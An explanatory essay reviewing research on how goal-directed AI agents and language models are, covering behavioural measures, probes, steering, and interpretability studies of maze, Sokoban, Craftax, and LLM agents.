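A trading agent that buys the right stocks but keeps the wrong ones may understand its goal without fully pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures this shortfall. If R is the agent's average score on a task,

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full ability}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

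The researchers estimate what full use of the model's abilities would achieve by testing each necessary skill separately and simulating an agent that combines them. In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy ruler and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

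Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Conversation length didn't explain the difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but still not as good as its abilities allowed.

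A fixed utility function could still explain the shortfall. Developers may have trained the models to be brief or to finish quickly, and a model whose utility function rewards speed as well as tall towers would stop measuring early. The models' ranking was similar across the tasks, which fits a stable trade-off between the two. An experimenter could test this by making extra measurements quicker, for example by letting the model request ten readings with one command. A model that had been saving time should then measure more.

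Distraction is harder to explain as a preference for speed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent moving through a grid behaved much the same when the researchers changed features unrelated to its goal, but objects that merely resembled goals influenced its path. The agent may have mistaken these objects for something useful, or it may have been responding to their appearance alone. In the second case, a utility function over reaching the assigned goal would mispredict the agent's moves whenever such an object was nearby.

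## Looking for goals inside trained networks

An agent that walks towards an object it has no use for may want it, wrongly believe it needs it, or be acting from habit. Its path can look the same in all three cases. But researchers who have a copy of a trained network can also examine the calculations that lead from what the agent sees to what it does.

These calculations could show that a goal is more than a convenient description. For that, the network would have to represent the goal in its internal activity and use that representation to choose actions, and changing the representation would have to change what the agent pursues. The log-policy reward can fail all three tests, because nothing inside the network has to correspond to it.

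Even this evidence couldn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs, because an observer could read any internal score on a reversed scale.

### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation. A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to predict some fact, such as where the cheese is, from the activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

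To find out whether the network uses it, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If h is the list of activations, p the probe's weights and α the score the researchers want, the smallest edit that raises the score to α is

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha - h \cdot p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,p.$$

With activations of (1, 0) and weights of (3, 4), the score is 3. To raise it to 28, the formula adds the weights to the activations once, giving (4, 4). Adding a chosen direction to the activations is called *steering*.

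### The cheese channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal activations of the agent that sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is.

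They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mainly through the cheese's position, though they also carry other information.

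Changing one of the network's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. However, the agent sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to steer to locations far from its usual path to the corner. In small mazes without cheese, the agent's average probability per step of following the path to the chosen square was 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all 11. At 0.65 per step, it would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

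Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, that context determines which one it pursues, and that it represents them redundantly across the network. The evidence for redundancy is good. But a representation of where the cheese is seems closer to a belief than to a goal. An agent with one fixed utility function would also need to represent the cheese's location, and would go to the wrong place if someone edited that representation.

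Another of their experiments fits this interpretation. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any. Adding it instead had no effect. If the vector measured how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent want cheese more, unless the desire was already at its maximum. Making the agent avoid cheese that it still represents correctly would be a clearer change of goal.

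### Changing a few weights

Probes were less useful for an agent trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent has about 5 million parameters. Linear probes on its activations accurately predicted which goals it seemed to be pursuing, but so did probes on the raw description of the game. An observer can often guess the next goal from what the agent is carrying and what is nearby, so the probes' accuracy didn't show that the agent had an internal goal. Steering with the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

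Researchers had more success with the network's weights. They trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, made the original do as well as the copy on the new reward.

This shows how little has to change to redirect the agent. But the transplanted weights came from training on the new reward, so they may not reveal a goal the agent already had. The researchers found no common set of weights that they could redirect to any goal. They suggest that the agent has separate reflexes for separate goals, which further training strengthens or weakens. If so, a utility function fitted to the agent's behaviour would summarise the balance among these reflexes and might fail when a new situation triggered them in unusual proportions.

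### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence that a small network chooses actions for their consequences comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game from reward alone. One of their probes predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

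They also edited the activations to change each probe's prediction. The table compares how well the probes predicted the agent's behaviour with how often the edits changed it as intended. The last column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives tried had the intended effect.

| What the probe predicts | Predictive score (F1) | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
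|---|---|---|---|
| direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The second and third probes predict well, but editing the information they decode barely changes behaviour. Information that researchers can decode may therefore play little part in the agent's decisions, at least in the form the probe finds. The next target is the closest thing in the table to a goal, and editing it had the least effect.

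Internal evidence from the network can also correct an inference from behaviour. The agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level, although every step loses it 0.1 points. An IRL method that assumed optimal behaviour would infer that the agent likes walking in circles. But the agent's plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start of a level removes about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to be gaining time to plan.

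Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning method:

1. The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
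4. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Most of the plan is in 59 channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but understanding the mechanism let the researchers get it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong.

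Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the path activations to a value function, but these activations contain no penalty for longer paths. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this timing difference to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A reward fitted to the agent's ordinary behaviour would include a penalty for each step, so it would mispredict that choice.

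Planning is therefore compatible with a fixed utility function but doesn't show that the agent has one. It does make it less plausible that the agent acts only on habit, because its present move depends on where later moves would lead. But an agent could plan equally well if its goal were the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next. In the Sokoban network, the goal seems to be built into the connections that start paths at boxes and targets, so it stays the same from level to level. The experiments don't test what the network would do if a level contained two kinds of target.

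### Maps and plans in a language model

Language models are much harder to analyse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moves through a grid towards a goal, choosing one step at a time. The model sees the whole grid as text, so it doesn't need to remember or explore. The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with layouts ranging from open rooms to mazes, and could calculate the best moves exactly.

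They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39% on 11 × 11 grids. The reconstructed maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but often marked several neighbouring squares as well and missed many of the walls.

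A second set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves, all at once so that the probe couldn't build a plan from its own earlier guesses. Reasoning changed what these probes could find:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares identified correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Next move predicted correctly | 41.5% | 66.5% |

For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. They predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the general layout towards the next action. An observer looking for a goal should therefore check activations at several points, because a goal that guided the reasoning may be hard to find once the model has chosen a move.

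The researchers also used the decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs about the grid or from not pursuing the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one, which might mean that the model was heading for the goal but had misjudged the layout. However, 87% of all its moves were optimal on the true grid and only 83% on the decoded one, so the true grid explained its behaviour slightly better than its supposed beliefs did. An inaccurate map can also make a mistake look sensible by chance, especially in an open room where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

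The interventions were less successful than the probes. The researchers took activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied them into the model. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once always changed it, but this replaces so much of the model's information about the grid that it reveals little about where the decision happens. Probes can read the maps and plans from the activations, but the study doesn't show that the model uses them in the form the probes found.

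### The useless key

In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

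One explanation is that the model has a second goal and puts some value on having keys. The researchers suspect that it learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. But it ignored the key in 83% of runs without a door, so any such goal is weak or depends on the situation. Taking a key on an equally short path adds no steps, so that result doesn't measure how much the model would give up for a key.

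The model may instead have believed that it needed the key. The instructions for these grids explained how keys and doors work, stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door, and gave an example grid with a door. A model that didn't process the current grid carefully could easily assume that it had a door too. The model would then have the same goal as before but a false belief about how to reach it.

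The third possibility is habit. The letter K, or the word "key", might make the model more likely to move toward the key even if it doesn't value the key or expect to need it.

Experiments could separate these explanations. If the detours come from a mistaken belief, telling the model that the grid has no doors should stop them. If they come from a habit tied to the word "key", an object with a meaningless name that also opens doors should attract the model less. If they come from a second goal, they should continue after the model is told there are no doors, and the model should be willing to take a longer detour when that goal is more valuable to it. Researchers could also train the map probe to recognise doors and check whether it detects an imaginary one in the runs where the model goes for the key.

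### Reading preferences out of larger models

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read a description of the outcome. In larger models, these predictions accounted for the model's answers in forced-choice surveys almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those answers. This shows that the preference ranking can be decoded from the activations, but not that it produces the answers.

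Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked the open models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict it. The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and it remained above 0.8 for topics left out of training. In Gemma, they also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task received the addition. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

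In Gemma, this comes close to meeting all three conditions for an internal goal. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, although its probe was more accurate. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as general approval. Other, unrelated directions also predict Gemma's choices.

The evidence for the fixed-utility assumption is mixed. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe switched from scoring harmless tasks higher to scoring harmful ones higher. A separate text-analysis model, trained to predict the same utilities from the wording, did not switch. Gemma therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to evaluate tasks in both roles, but with different results. One utility function could cover both roles if it included the role as part of the state. However, a probe trained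 on the ordinary assistant predicted the evil character's preferences only weakly (correlation 0.24), so the machinery is only partly shared. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath all the roles.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result for a then-frontier model. It identifies directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions and compares them with the model's stated preferences among 64 activities. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more tended to rank lower (−0.74).

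Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. If the model had chosen the activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points. These directions clearly affect stated preferences, but they may do so partly by changing what the model believes the activity is like. Similarly, a person told that a party will be blissful may want to go more without any change in what they value.

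None of these studies recovers a whole utility function from a frontier model. The Claude study covers stated preferences among a few dozen activities, and the most complete intervention worked in one 27-billion-parameter model. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of networks' internal workings come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that agents are harder to explain. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts* described a method for naming concepts that Claude represents but doesn't write down. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word in the model's vocabulary, and it may miss well-practised behaviour entirely.

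Researchers can also mistake other internal quantities for utility. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons", whose activity reflects the reward a language model can expect from its current position. They were found with a probe trained to predict whether the finished answer would earn a reward. A model could predict success without choosing its words to achieve it. Similarly, the CoinRun network's critic gave its highest estimates next to a wall that the agent then ran through. Steering could test whether such predictions guide the model, but a failed test would prove little. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a steering direction from signals that predict correct answers. Steering with them changed the output, but not in the intended way.

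A stronger test of Gemma's preference direction would use a decision the model makes during other work, such as the choice of charity in the bill-paying example. Researchers could fit the probe to choices between tasks, use it to predict the donations, and steer the model to see whether the donations change as predicted. Repeating this across roles and over long conversations would show whether one internal scale governs the model's actions or only its choices between tasks.
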